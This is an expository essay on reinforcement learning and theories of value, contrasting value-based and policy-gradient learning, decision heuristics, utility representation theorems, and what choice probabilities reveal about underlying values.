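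A Q-learning system can learn that an action is good without learning why. In an example from *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019), it learns that turning left at a junction is good without learning that the turn leads to Cedar Street. Morris and Cushman tested whether people also rely on stored values like these. In the kind of task they used, a left choice leads to a green screen 80 per cent of the time and a yellow one otherwise, while a right choice leads to yellow 80 per cent of the time and green otherwise. The player then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. Suppose a player goes left, lands on yellow by chance and wins. A player who plans ahead will go right next time, because right usually leads to yellow, while one who has only learned that left is good will go left again.

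People show a mixture of the two patterns. Critics had suggested that players who went left again were also planning, but were choosing a whole sequence of moves at once. Morris and Cushman changed the payoffs to rule this out, and players still tended to repeat rewarded first choices. This is evidence that people don't always plan, but weaker evidence that they store values, because a system that made rewarded actions more likely without storing a value for them would also go left again.

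In *actor-critic* methods, a policy, the actor, chooses the actions, and a value estimator, the critic, only helps to train it. Suppose the critic's values are accurate and the actor currently enters the corridor half the time and takes the 0.6 half the time. The corridor is worth 1, and the start is worth 0.75, the average of 0.9 and 0.6.

- If the actor enters the corridor, the prediction error is 0.9 − 0.75 = +0.15, so training makes this action more likely.
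- If the actor takes the immediate reward, the error is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, so training makes this action less likely, even though the reward was positive.

After enough training, the actor almost always enters the corridor. It can then choose without its critic, like the route-picking policy for the drive home. But deleting Q from a Q-learning system would leave it with no way to choose.

Sripada counts actor-critic methods in favour of the common-currency view because they compare outcomes on a single scale during learning. This claim about learning is much weaker than the view's original claim, because a trained actor can choose the corridor without comparing the values of its options.

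Many systems combine the two designs. A robot arm can move in so many ways that it can't check the value of each movement. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) explains that engineers typically train an actor to stand in for the "max" in Q-learning. Such a system learns a value for every action, but the actor, which is a policy, proposes the movement.

### How learned values go wrong

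Learning from other estimates is efficient, but it passes on their errors. If the corridor's estimated value is 2 when it should be 1, each update pulls the start towards 1.8 instead of 0.9. The error then spreads to any state that leads to the start. Discounting shrinks the error at each step, but each estimate along the way can add its own.

Park, Frans and colleagues measured this with a simulated combination lock in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). At each of several hundred or several thousand positions, the system chooses between two actions. The correct one moves it forward, and the other sends it back to the beginning. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which uses a value estimate after every step, with a version that adds up 64 steps of actual rewards before using one. Ordinary Q-learning got worse faster as the lock got longer. Its value estimates were much less accurate,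 especially at the positions furthest from the end. Making the network larger helped little or not at all.

The two versions had similar prediction errors, so the ordinary version's training signal gave little sign of how inaccurate its values were. An estimate can agree closely with neighbouring estimates when all of them are wrong, so a small prediction error is poor evidence that a system has learned the true value of its options.

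When a system learns from old recordings, using actual rewards for more steps can give a good move a low value because several bad moves followed it. Abraham and colleagues kept the one-step update but added a penalty for value estimates that break certain rules. One rule is that behaving as well as possible from some point must be worth at least as much, on average, as following the recorded actions for a while and then behaving as well as possible. Their method did better than both one-step and longer updates across a range of simulated robot tasks.

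Accurate values may still not be enough for a system that acts through a separate policy. Park and colleagues point out that the policy must learn the best action in every state, which can be very complicated when the goal is far away. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) identifies a related problem, that the policy becomes less sensitive to information about the goal as the distance to it grows.

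Q-learning also tends to overestimate action values. Suppose two actions are worth exactly 0, but the estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The higher of the two estimates will be 0.2 three times out of four and −0.2 otherwise, which averages 0.1. With ten such actions, it will almost always be 0.2. Picking the highest estimate favours actions whose estimates are too high by luck, and the update then copies the excess to earlier states. Sutton and Barto call this *maximization bias*. One remedy, double learning, keeps two separate sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to score it.

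A system can also fail because it never learns what an option is worth. Suppose the system in the example has learned that the immediate reward is worth 0.6 and, after three trips through the corridor, values that path at 0.45. If it always picks the option with the higher value, it will keep taking the immediate reward and never update its estimate for the corridor. One more trip would have raised that estimate to 0.619.

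The usual solution is to pick a random action occasionally. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the right values in a small problem only if the system keeps trying every action in every state. But random actions can also hurt performance. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a system has to walk past a cliff and makes a random move about one time in ten. Q-learning correctly learns that the shortest path runs along the edge, but the system sometimes falls off because of its random moves. A related method called Sarsa learns the value of the way the system behaves, random moves included, so it takes a longer, safer path and does better during training.

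Larger problems have too many states to try them all. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, so a program has to estimate the values of most of them from similar positions. Sutton and Barto note that TD-Gammon, which plays backgammon extremely well, may make very bad moves in many positions that never come up in games against experts. Estimating values from similar states also makes learning less stable. When it is combined with learning from other estimates and learning from another policy's behaviour, errors can grow instead of shrink. Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*.

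### Where the reward comes from

In a 1988 paper with the first formal results on temporal-difference learning, Sutton pointed out that a system can learn to predict from ordinary experience, without a teacher, by checking its predictions against later events. But experience alone doesn't determine what is worth predicting. The system in the example can discover that the corridor leads to the exit, but someone had to decide in advance that reaching the exit should count as 1.

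Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only what they really want. A chess program should receive a reward for winning and none for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces even when this loses the game. In Sutskever's example, then, losing a piece should lower the value function's estimate of the player's chance of winning, but should not bring a penalty.

Small changes to the reward can reverse a choice. Suppose a designer subtracts 1 from every reward in the example, perhaps to encourage speed. The corridor path now brings −1 and then 0, for a total of −1, while the immediate reward becomes −0.4, so the system will take the immediate reward. Subtracting 1 from utilities that only represent a ranking would leave the choice unchanged, but the system adds up rewards, so the corridor path loses an additional 1 for its extra step.

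The same dependence limits what reinforcement learning can explain about how agents compare different kinds of goods. In Sripada's account, the reward function specifies an agent's basic aims, such as nourishment and safety, and gives each a weight. The agent can then learn how much a hunting trip or a locked door contributes to those aims. But it doesn't learn how much nourishment is worth in terms of safety, because the weights already fix that. Learning therefore extends an existing common scale from the basic rewards to everything that leads to them.

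In animals, evolution presumably largely set these weights, and the pain and pleasure that Damasio describes may be how the body applies them. An engineer can set them for a robot by typing in two numbers. If the engineer gives too little weight to safety, more accurate learning will not correct the mistake, and the robot will become better at taking risks the engineer did not want.

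## The view that a system can learn what to do without valuing options

In Sripada's account and in Q-learning, every option gets a numerical value before the choice. Hayden and Niv argue that brains often skip this step. They accept that people can work out what an orange is worth when there is a reason to, but doubt that people usually choose by doing so.

By "value" they mean only the worth of a single good, such as one orange, on a scale that covers every kind of good and measures how much each is worth, not just which is better. In the notation of the previous section, this is the reward r, not V or Q, which are sums of future rewards.

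Hayden and Niv suggest that many choices don't require a common scale of value. A very thirsty person choosing between an orange and a car takes the orange, and someone who has to get across town takes the car. Neither needs to know how many oranges a car is worth. If two options meet the same need about equally well, the brain may pick at random or repeat an earlier choice. Hayden and Niv also mention shoppers who agonise over brands of tuna to save less money than their time is worth, which would be odd if the brain routinely converted time and money into one unit. The tuna example is weak evidence, because a system that compares noisy values would also be slow when the values are close.

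Hayden and Niv have a better argument, based on an old gambling puzzle. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the average prize (a 1/2 chance of $1, a 1/4 chance of $2, and so on), so the average is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that this is because the subjective value of money grows more slowly than the amount. Hayden and Niv answer that subjective value would have to level off so fast that the same curve fails to predict other choices. They cite evidence that simple rules that don't use value fit people's behaviour in this game better.

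### Comparing options without a total

One such rule is the *priority heuristic*. The chooser compares the options on one feature, picks the clear winner if there is one, and otherwise moves on to the next feature. For example, a renter might compare rents first and go by size only if the rents differ by less than £75.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 40 m² |
| B | £950 | 50 m² |
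| C | £1,000 | 60 m² |

The renter prefers B to A and C to B because of their size, but A to C because of the rent. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of utilities fits them, and the renter doesn't have even as-if value. According to Hayden and Niv, the priority heuristic accounts for several such cycles in people's choices, along with other departures from standard theory.

A renter could also count the features on which each flat wins. In laboratory studies where people chose which facts to see, they tended to look up one feature for all the options before moving to the next. This fits the idea that they compared the options feature by feature, although someone could gather the facts in that order and still add them up for each option afterwards.

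*Decision by sampling*, which Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006, relies on counting. The renter compares £950 with a few rents that come to mind, say £800, £1,000, £1,100 and £1,200, and it is cheaper than three of the four. Someone from a cheaper town would recall lower rents, and the same flat might be cheaper than none of them. Hayden and Niv class this as choice without valuation, which is right by their definition because the count is not a stable worth on a universal scale. But the count measures how good the rent looks and affects the choice, so by the definitions in the first section it is a causal value signal, though a temporary one.

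One of Hayden and Niv's examples is a swarm of bees looking for a nest site. The sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators. A scout checks three or four of these, and not very accurately. If the site seems good enough, the scout returns and signals its quality to the others, which attracts more support for that site.

Suppose two sites start with the same number of supporters, and support grows by 50 per cent in each round for the first and 30 per cent for the second. The first site has about four times as many supporters after 10 rounds and more than 17 times as many after 20. The swarm reaches a clear decision, but the size of the majority no longer shows how much better the first site is. Some theories of the brain describe a similar process, in which support for each option builds up until support for one of them reaches a threshold.

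The swarm still uses some valuation, because each scout roughly estimates a site's quality and the estimates affect the outcome. But no bee adds up the 20 features of each site and compares the totals.

### Learning a policy from reward

These rules explain how a chooser could compare options whose features it already knows. Hayden and Niv's main alternative to valuation is that the brain may learn by directly adjusting its tendency to take each action, as *policy-gradient* methods do in machine learning. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is one of the simplest of these methods.

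Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy-gradient learner can store a weight h for each action and turn the weights into probabilities with the *softmax* rule:

π(k) = e^h(k) / Σ e^h(j)

Here π(k) is the probability of action k, and the sum runs over all the actions. Equal weights give equal probabilities, and raising one weight makes that action more likely. The average reward under this policy is

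J = Σ π(j) r(j)

To increase J, the learner needs to know how J changes when one weight changes. Raising h(k) slightly increases π(k) at the rate π(k)(1 − π(k)) and decreases the probability of each other action j at the rate π(j)π(k). Adding up the effects on reward gives

∂J/∂h(k) = Σ π(j) r(j) (1[j = k] − π(k))

where 1[j = k] equals 1 if j is the action k and 0 if it is any other. The learner can't compute this sum, because it doesn't know what every action pays. But the sum is an average in which each action counts as often as the policy picks it, so a learner that takes action a and receives reward r has a fair sample of it. REINFORCE takes a small step in the direction of that sample:

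h(k) ← h(k) + α r (1[a = k] − π(k))

The *step size* α sets how far the weights move. When all rewards are positive, this rule raises the weight of whichever action the learner takes, even the worst one. Bad actions lose out only because good ones gain more. Most versions reduce this noise by subtracting a *baseline* b from the reward:

h(k) ← h(k) + α (r − b)(1[a = k] − π(k))

The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the action taken. It leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because 1[a = k] averages π(k):

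average of b(1[a = k] − π(k)) = b(π(k) − π(k)) = 0

A common baseline is the average of past rewards. Some methods for training language models use the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. The baseline can also be a critic's estimate of V, which makes the method closely related to the actor-critic methods described earlier.

Suppose the four actions start with equal probabilities, the step size is 0.1, and the baseline is 2.25, the average reward. The learner happens to take the third action and receives 3 drops, 0.75 more than the baseline. That action's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.056, and each of the other weights falls by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.019. The probability of the third action rises from 25 to 26.4 per cent, and each of the others falls to 24.5 per cent.

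| Action taken | Drops | Change in its weight with the baseline | Change in its weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.094 | +0.075 |
| Second | 2 | −0.019 | +0.150 |
| Third | 3 | +0.056 | +0.225 |
| Fourth | 3 | +0.056 | +0.225 |

Each weight also changes when the learner takes one of the other actions. Averaged over all four possible draws, the first action's weight falls by 0.031 in both versions, even though the two look very different.

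### What the final weights reveal

On the same task, Q-learning would end up with estimates near 1, 2, 3 and 3. A policy learner's weights are not trained to match the rewards. In Hayden and Niv's simplified illustration, they might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2 partway through learning and 0, 0, 1 and 0 at the end. Under softmax, the gaps would have to be larger to make the choice nearly certain. The fourth action gives as much reward as the third but ends up with the same weight as the first, perhaps only because the learner tried the third action more often early on.

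The weights also don't reflect the overall level of reward. If every action yielded 10 more drops, the average would rise by 10 too, and with that average as the baseline, the same sequence of actions would produce exactly the same weights. By the standard set in the first section, weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 are not even a readable value signal, because they indicate only which action wins.

This loss of information takes time. After one step from equal weights, the average changes are −0.031, −0.006, +0.019 and +0.019, which have the same order and relative spacing as the payments. Someone who inspected the learner at that stage could wrongly conclude that it was storing values.

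Hayden and Niv's claim that the learner eventually breaks ties also needs qualification. If the learner started from equal weights and followed the exact formula for ∂J/∂h(k), the third and fourth actions would keep equal weights forever, because nothing distinguishes them. Random draws can separate them. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that REINFORCE without a baseline, in one-step choices like this one, almost surely converges on the best action with any constant step size. However, the proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, so it does not cover ties.

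Some behaviour fits policy learning better than value learning. In a 2011 study by Li and Daw, people chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. A value learner would use each option's result to update only that option, but people seemed to raise their preference for one option and lower it for the other, as a policy learner does. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a REINFORCE-type learner fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched value learner did.

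In a 2015 study by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the less rewarding option of the first pair and the less punishing option of the second, they tended to pick the latter, even though it sometimes punished them. A learner with accurate values would not do this, but a policy learner might, because it has learned to avoid the first option and favour the second. A learner that stored each option's value relative to its usual alternative would make the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against a fixed common scale than against stored values in general.

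### Whether the value has only moved

Fox and Loewenstein (2025) object in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that policy-gradient methods need value to learn, even though they don't need it to act. This is hard to see in the juice example because each choice ends the episode, so the immediate reward and the value are the same.

The immediate reward and the return differ in the corridor example from the previous section. If REINFORCE used the immediate reward, it would learn to take the 0.6 instead of entering the corridor. To learn correctly, it has to use the whole return, which is 0.9 for the corridor. That return is an estimate of Q from a single trip. The system computes it at the end of the episode, adjusts the policy and then discards it. Fox and Loewenstein call such values "volatile". They point out that Q-learning's policy is volatile in the same sense, because Q-learning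 works out what to do from its values each time.

Critics also question whether policy learning is the simpler theory. *Value-free reinforcement learning*, by Bennett, Niv and Langdon, presents it as a minimal model of behaviour. Policy learning may give researchers fewer quantities to fit, but a basic policy learner has to remember the entire episode until the return is known, while a value learner can update after every step. More fundamentally, both methods are meant to maximise total reward, an aim defined in terms of value. Researchers who want to remove value from their theories would therefore have to question the aim as well as the method.

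The objection also affects Hayden and Niv's narrower target. If one action brings juice and another brings rest, the learner can't compute r − b until something has put both on one scale. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes this common currency for reward, though they add that these rewards need not be as consistent as economic theory requires. This large concession brings back a common scale for single goods during learning.

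This view still holds as a claim about how a trained system chooses. The reward helped produce the policy, but the trained policy doesn't use it when choosing an action, just as the trained actor in an actor-critic system doesn't use its critic.

The two sides mostly mean different things by "value" and have different roles for it in mind. Hayden and Niv deny that choosing normally depends on a separate value component that reports worth on a common scale. Fox and Loewenstein hold that learning needs a causal value signal, since changing the return would change later choices. Both claims are true of REINFORCE. Both are also compatible with as-if value, because an observer can assign the highest utility to whichever action the policy reliably picks.

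The reply is more convincing for a finished program than for an animal. A program can receive its reward as a number from outside, while an animal's own brain has to register how good the juice is. An animal also keeps learning while it chooses, so its brain may contain a value signal even if it doesn't use that signal to choose. And its learned weights don't adjust when its needs change, just as the route-picking policy doesn't adjust when the tank is almost empty. Hayden and Niv can answer that the brain calculates values when it needs to, but then the brain must be able to calculate them.

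### Learning without reward

*Imitation learning* avoids the objection about reward because it doesn't use any. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) contrasts learning from reward with learning from explicit demonstration, and imitation is of the second kind. The learner sees what a demonstrator did in each situation and makes those actions more likely. For a softmax policy, a standard update is

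h(k) ← h(k) + α (1[a = k] − π(k))

where a is now the demonstrator's action. This is the REINFORCE update with r − b fixed at 1. If the demonstrator takes the third action, the learner raises its weight by 0.075 and lowers each of the others by 0.025, without ever finding out how much juice any action pays. If the demonstrator takes the third action seven times in ten and the fourth action otherwise, the learner will approach the same proportions. It copies mistakes just as faithfully, because nothing in the examples marks them as mistakes.

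Often the demonstrator still values the options, since a human driver who demonstrates a route presumably wants to get home quickly. But the demonstrator could also be the two-line route program from the first section. A learner that copied this program would store no value for either route, although whoever wrote the program presumably had a reason for preferring the ring road in the rain.

A system can also learn by strengthening whatever action it has just taken. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found signs of this in seven datasets from 594 people. In the main task, people repeatedly saw a set of two to six pictures and had to learn which of three keys went with each. They were told only whether each answer was right or wrong. The more often a value learner has pressed a wrong key for a picture, the less likely it should be to press that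 key again. People's errors fit this pattern when there were few pictures, but with six pictures they no longer did in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size.

The best-fitting model combined a fast but limited working memory with a slow habit process. The habit process strengthens the link between a picture and the key pressed, whether the answer was right or wrong. On its own it performs at chance, but working memory leads the person to press the right key often enough that the habit process mostly repeats good choices. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a related model, in which the habit process copies the main policy's action probabilities and not just the actions taken.

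Collins's model leaves out a slowly learned estimate of each action's value, but it still learns from reward because it uses feedback through working memory. Collins can't rule out that such an estimate plays some part, since a model with all three processes could reproduce the pattern of errors, although it fitted the data less well overall.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* gives a reason not to generalise too quickly. It covers a task in which people chose repeatedly among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points. The models that an automated search found for this task do keep a number for each option, and replace the chosen option's number with the latest reward. This number is a crude forecast based on a single result, but it is a stored value that the models use to choose. The difference may lie partly in the tasks, because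 remembering how much each option gave is more useful when rewards range from 1 to 100 points than when feedback is only right or wrong.

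## What consistent choices reveal about the mechanism behind them

Fox and Loewenstein's dispute with Hayden and Niv is hard to settle by watching behaviour, because very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. Decision theorists have worked out what an observer can infer from consistent choices alone.

### The theorem for a finite set of options

Write A ≽ B for "the chooser finds A at least as good as B". The theorem needs two conditions:

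- *Completeness*: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences over a finite set are complete and transitive if and only if some utility function u represents them, meaning that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

One half of the proof is immediate because ≥ is complete and transitive for numbers. For the other half, let u(A) be the number of options that A is at least as good as, including A itself.

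- If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. So u(A) ≥ u(B).
- If B is not at least as good as A, then by completeness A ≽ B. A's count includes everything in B's count, and also A itself. So u(A) > u(B).

We can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If someone prefers tea to coffee and both to water, tea scores 3, coffee 2 and water 1. Any other numbers in the same order would represent these preferences equally well. The count fails for the renter in the previous section, whose preferences among three flats form a cycle. Each flat is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2, even though the renter isn't indifferent between them.

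Completeness is a demanding requirement if preferences are judgements, because a person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. But if "prefers" only means "picks", every forced choice counts as a preference. A machine that always makes the same choice from the same pair can therefore violate only transitivity.

### What gambles add

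A ranking alone doesn't settle choices among gambles. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived more informative numbers from those choices. For someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. We then find the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the person considers exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that gamble gives a three in four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75.

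This works if the person's preferences among gambles meet two further conditions. *Continuity* requires that if Bangkok ranks between the other two cities, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as Bangkok. *Independence* requires that replacing one prize in a gamble with one at least as good, and changing nothing else, never makes the gamble worse. Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function ranks every gamble by its average utility. The person's choices then determine everything about that function except its zero point and its unit. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would represent the same preferences as 0, 0.75 and 1, but 1, 2 and 5 would not. Because the utilities don't measure absolute amounts, someone who would love all three cities and someone who would hate them all could have identical numbers.

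Many people break the independence condition. In an example based on one by the economist Maurice Allais, a draw picks one of 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, but gamble 3 to gamble 4. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both gambles, so under independence the chooser can ignore it. Without that column, the two pairs are identical, so no utility function can produce both preferences by averaging. These people may still rank the four gambles without a cycle, so they can have as-if value in the weaker, ordinal sense but not in the stronger one.

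### Why this is only as-if value

Suppose one machine stores the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water, and serves whichever available drink has the higher number. Another stores only a table of which drink to serve from each pair: tea over coffee, coffee over water, tea over water. Both machines make the same choice from every pair, so an observer would assign them the same utilities, although only the first machine contains any.

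An engineer could tell the two machines apart by opening them up and changing what they store. Raising the first machine's number for water to 4 makes it choose water over both of the other drinks. Reversing the second machine's stored choice between tea and water changes only that choice and creates a cycle.

The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage made a similar point using the example of an expert billiards player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly and calculates at lightning speed. Nobody thinks that players do this. The prediction works because a player must get roughly the same results by some means to be an expert. Friedman likewise argued that firms act as if they maximised profit, whether their owners calculate or follow habit, because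 firms that fail to do so tend to go out of business.

Training has a comparable effect on a learned policy because it favours changes that bring more reward, whatever happens inside the system. A well-trained system should therefore act roughly as if it maximised something, whether or not it has a value component.

Friedman wanted predictions, and an as-if model is often enough for those while conditions stay the same. The mechanism matters more when conditions change. If the billiards table sloped, a player who really did calculate could add the slope to the formulas, while one who relied on practice would have to practise again. The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg argue that these theorems can't serve a more ambitious purpose, which is to define what a person's degrees of belief and utilities are.

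### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that anyone who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose the renter lives in flat A and will pay £10 to move to any flat she prefers. She pays to move from A to B, then to C, then back to A. She is now £30 poorer, in the flat where she started, and willing to pay for the same moves again.

This gives her a reason to change her preferences, but it doesn't show that she needs utilities to do so. If her choices came from a lookup table, reversing one entry would break the cycle. She could also keep the cycle and limit her losses to £20 by never returning to a flat she has left. Even a machine that computes utilities can lose money this way if they change over time. If the utility it assigns to each flat falls while it lives there, it will pay to leave and later pay to come back. Whether a chooser can avoid the money pump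 therefore reveals little about its parts. Patients with ventromedial damage, however, struggle to keep simple preferences consistent, and that is evidence about what the region does.

Some philosophers doubt that cycles are always mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, a buyer compares cars A and B mainly on speed, B and C mainly on safety, and A and C mainly on beauty. Larry Temkin and others see no reason why these preferences should be transitive. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the option should include that. But applying this reply without limits would make as-if value trivial. If "A next to B" and "A next to C" count as different options, pairwise choices can't form a cycle, and utilities will fit anything the buyer does.

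### Rules that imitate utility

Piantadosi and Hayden found a more plausible alternative to utility than a lookup table. Their rule compares two gambles by dividing the difference between them on each feature by their average on that feature. It then picks the gamble that is better on the feature with the larger relative difference.

| | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
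| Chance of winning | 80% | 50% | 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46 |
| Prize | £10 | £14 | 4 / 12 = 0.33 |

The gambles differ more in their chance of winning than in their prizes, so the rule picks gamble 1. That gamble also has the higher expected value, £8 against £7, although the rule never calculates either figure. If gamble 2's prize rises to £20, the relative difference in prizes becomes 0.67 and the rule switches to gamble 2, which now has an expected value of £10.

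The match is exact. Let P and R be the average probability and prize, and let p and r be half the difference on each, so that the gambles are (P + p, R + r) and (P − p, R − r). The first has the higher expected value when

(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves pR + rP > 0, or

p/P > −r/R

If the first gamble has the higher probability and the smaller prize, it is chosen when its relative advantage in probability is larger than its relative disadvantage in prize.

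The approach extends to any number of features if utility depends only on a sum with one term for each feature. The chooser can take the difference between the options on each feature, add the differences and check whether the result is above zero. This also works for products, because taking logarithms turns them into sums. The chooser never computes a total for either option, but the summed difference equals the gap between their totals, so the chooser still needs a common scale on which to add size to rent.

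Piantadosi and Hayden acknowledge that their rule doesn't handle more than two options at once. For gambles like these, a knockout would avoid this problem. The chooser compares two gambles, keeps the winner, and compares it with the next. Because each choice agrees with expected value, the chooser will end up with the best gamble.

In simulations of many pairs of random gambles, the difference on whichever feature the rule used had a correlation of 0.83 with the difference in expected value. A researcher who recorded a brain signal that tracked this feature difference could easily mistake it for a comparison of values.

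Padoa-Schioppa replied that the rule applies to far fewer decisions than they thought. Someone choosing between apple juice and orange juice can't calculate a relative difference in flavour, because neither flavour is larger than the other. In his view, the only way to compare them is to compute how much each is worth to the chooser. He also argued that the rule fails for lottery tickets with a price, where utility is the probability of winning times the prize, minus the ticket price.

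Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Response*, dealt easily with the tickets. With c as half the difference in cost, the same algebra shows that the first ticket is better when

p/P + r/R > c/(PR)

and this compares the tickets without working out the utility of either. For the juices, they proposed a lookup table that gives each flavour a number, and pointed out that Padoa-Schioppa's own earlier model contains such numbers. They conceded that their argument doesn't apply where a good has no intermediate stage of this kind.

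The answer about juice is a larger concession than the one about tickets, because a number for apple flavour that reflects how much someone likes it is already a value. If the two glasses are the same size, that value settles the choice. But Padoa-Schioppa overstates his case when he allows only one way to compare flavours. A person could remember that one glass of apple juice is as good as two of orange, which is an exchange rate and doesn't assign a value to either juice. Such memories would be enough for a few familiar goods, but keeping all the rates consistent across many goods would amount to having a common scale.

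### What choice probabilities add

The theorems so far depend only on which option the chooser picks. When a system's choices vary, we can also observe how often it picks each option, and under one training method these frequencies are exactly related to value.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an ideal policy always takes the action with the highest Q. Engineers often add a bonus for unpredictability so that the system keeps exploring. The bonus is the policy's *entropy*, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), multiplied by a number τ (tau) called the *temperature*. The logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely.

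Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the policy that maximises reward plus bonus. It is a softmax of the action values:

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(s,b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b. Q and V now include future bonuses as well as rewards, and the value of the situation is

V(s) = τ log Σ e^(Q(s,b)/τ)

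The bottom of the fraction is therefore e^(V(s)/τ), and taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

Suppose there are two options, with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and τ = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other removes V and leaves a Q difference of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The level of the two values remains unknown:

| Q of first option | Q of second option | V | Probabilities |
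|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| 101 | 100 | 101.31 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| −4 | −5 | −3.69 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

Adding a constant c to both Q values leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^(c/τ), which cancels. The constant can differ from one situation to the next. If a person chooses tea over coffee in a café with probability 0.73, and the left exit of a burning building over the right one with the same probability, an observer can't tell from these probabilities alone that the café is the better place to be. To infer the gap between two Q values, the observer also has to know the temperature, since a probability of 0.73 implies a gap of about 1 at τ = 1 and about 2 at τ = 2.

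Within a single situation, though, the policy now contains information about value. The juice learner in the previous section, trained on reward alone, could end up with weights that showed only which action it favoured. With an entropy bonus and τ = 1, the ideal probabilities for actions that pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops are about 5, 15, 40 and 40 per cent. The two best actions stay tied, and the gaps between the weights match the gaps between the payments.

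*Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) reached a similar result starting from the policy. When a policy-gradient learner with an entropy bonus stops changing, its weights equal the action values divided by the temperature, plus a constant for each situation. The researchers used this to estimate Q from the policy of an Atari-playing system, with a separate estimate of V to set the overall level of the values in each situation, and then improved the estimates by Q-learning. The combination did better across the full set of games than Q-learning or a standard actor-critic method. Nachum and colleagues went further and trained a single network to output Q, from which they calculated both the policy and V. Their system therefore has a value signal that affects its choices, but no separate critic.

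### Why a fitting formula is weak evidence

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the formula can fit any policy that gives every action some chance, whatever value is assigned to each situation. For each such policy and set of values, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal and gives the situations those values. If the choice ends the episode, the reward for each action is V + τ log π(a), where V is the situation's value and π(a) is the action's probability. With τ = 1, probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 fit rewards of −0.31 and −1.31 if V is 0, and rewards of 9.69 and 8.69 if V is 10.

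With ten situations and two actions in each, there are 20 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only ten independent probabilities, because the two probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so it leaves ten numbers undetermined.

Even a program that picks routes at random with fixed odds is therefore optimal for some reward. As with redescribed options, a representation that fits every possible policy can't be evidence for a particular mechanism. An observer who knows the true rewards can infer more. So can one who sees how the system behaves under the same rewards with two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments, which Cao and colleagues show is enough to identify the rewards up to a constant.

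### When the policy is not ideal

The formula gives value differences only if the policy is ideal for the given rewards and bonus. Nachum and colleagues prove that only the ideal policy and its values satisfy the equation linking policy, rewards and values in every situation. An observer can take logarithms of any other policy's probabilities, but the results needn't be differences in Q.

After the juice learner's first update, for instance, its third action had a probability of 26.4 per cent and the others 24.5 per cent each. At τ = 1, the formula implies that the third action is worth 0.075 drops more than the first, but the true difference is 2 drops. It also implies that the fourth action is worth no more than the first, because the learner hasn't tried it yet.

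A good policy can also be random in a way that doesn't depend on how much better one action is than another. Suppose a system takes the better of two actions, except that one time in ten it picks between them by tossing a coin. It chooses the better action 95 per cent of the time whether the true gap is 0.01 or 100, and the formula gives 2.94 in both cases. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, such policies show which action is best but not by how much.

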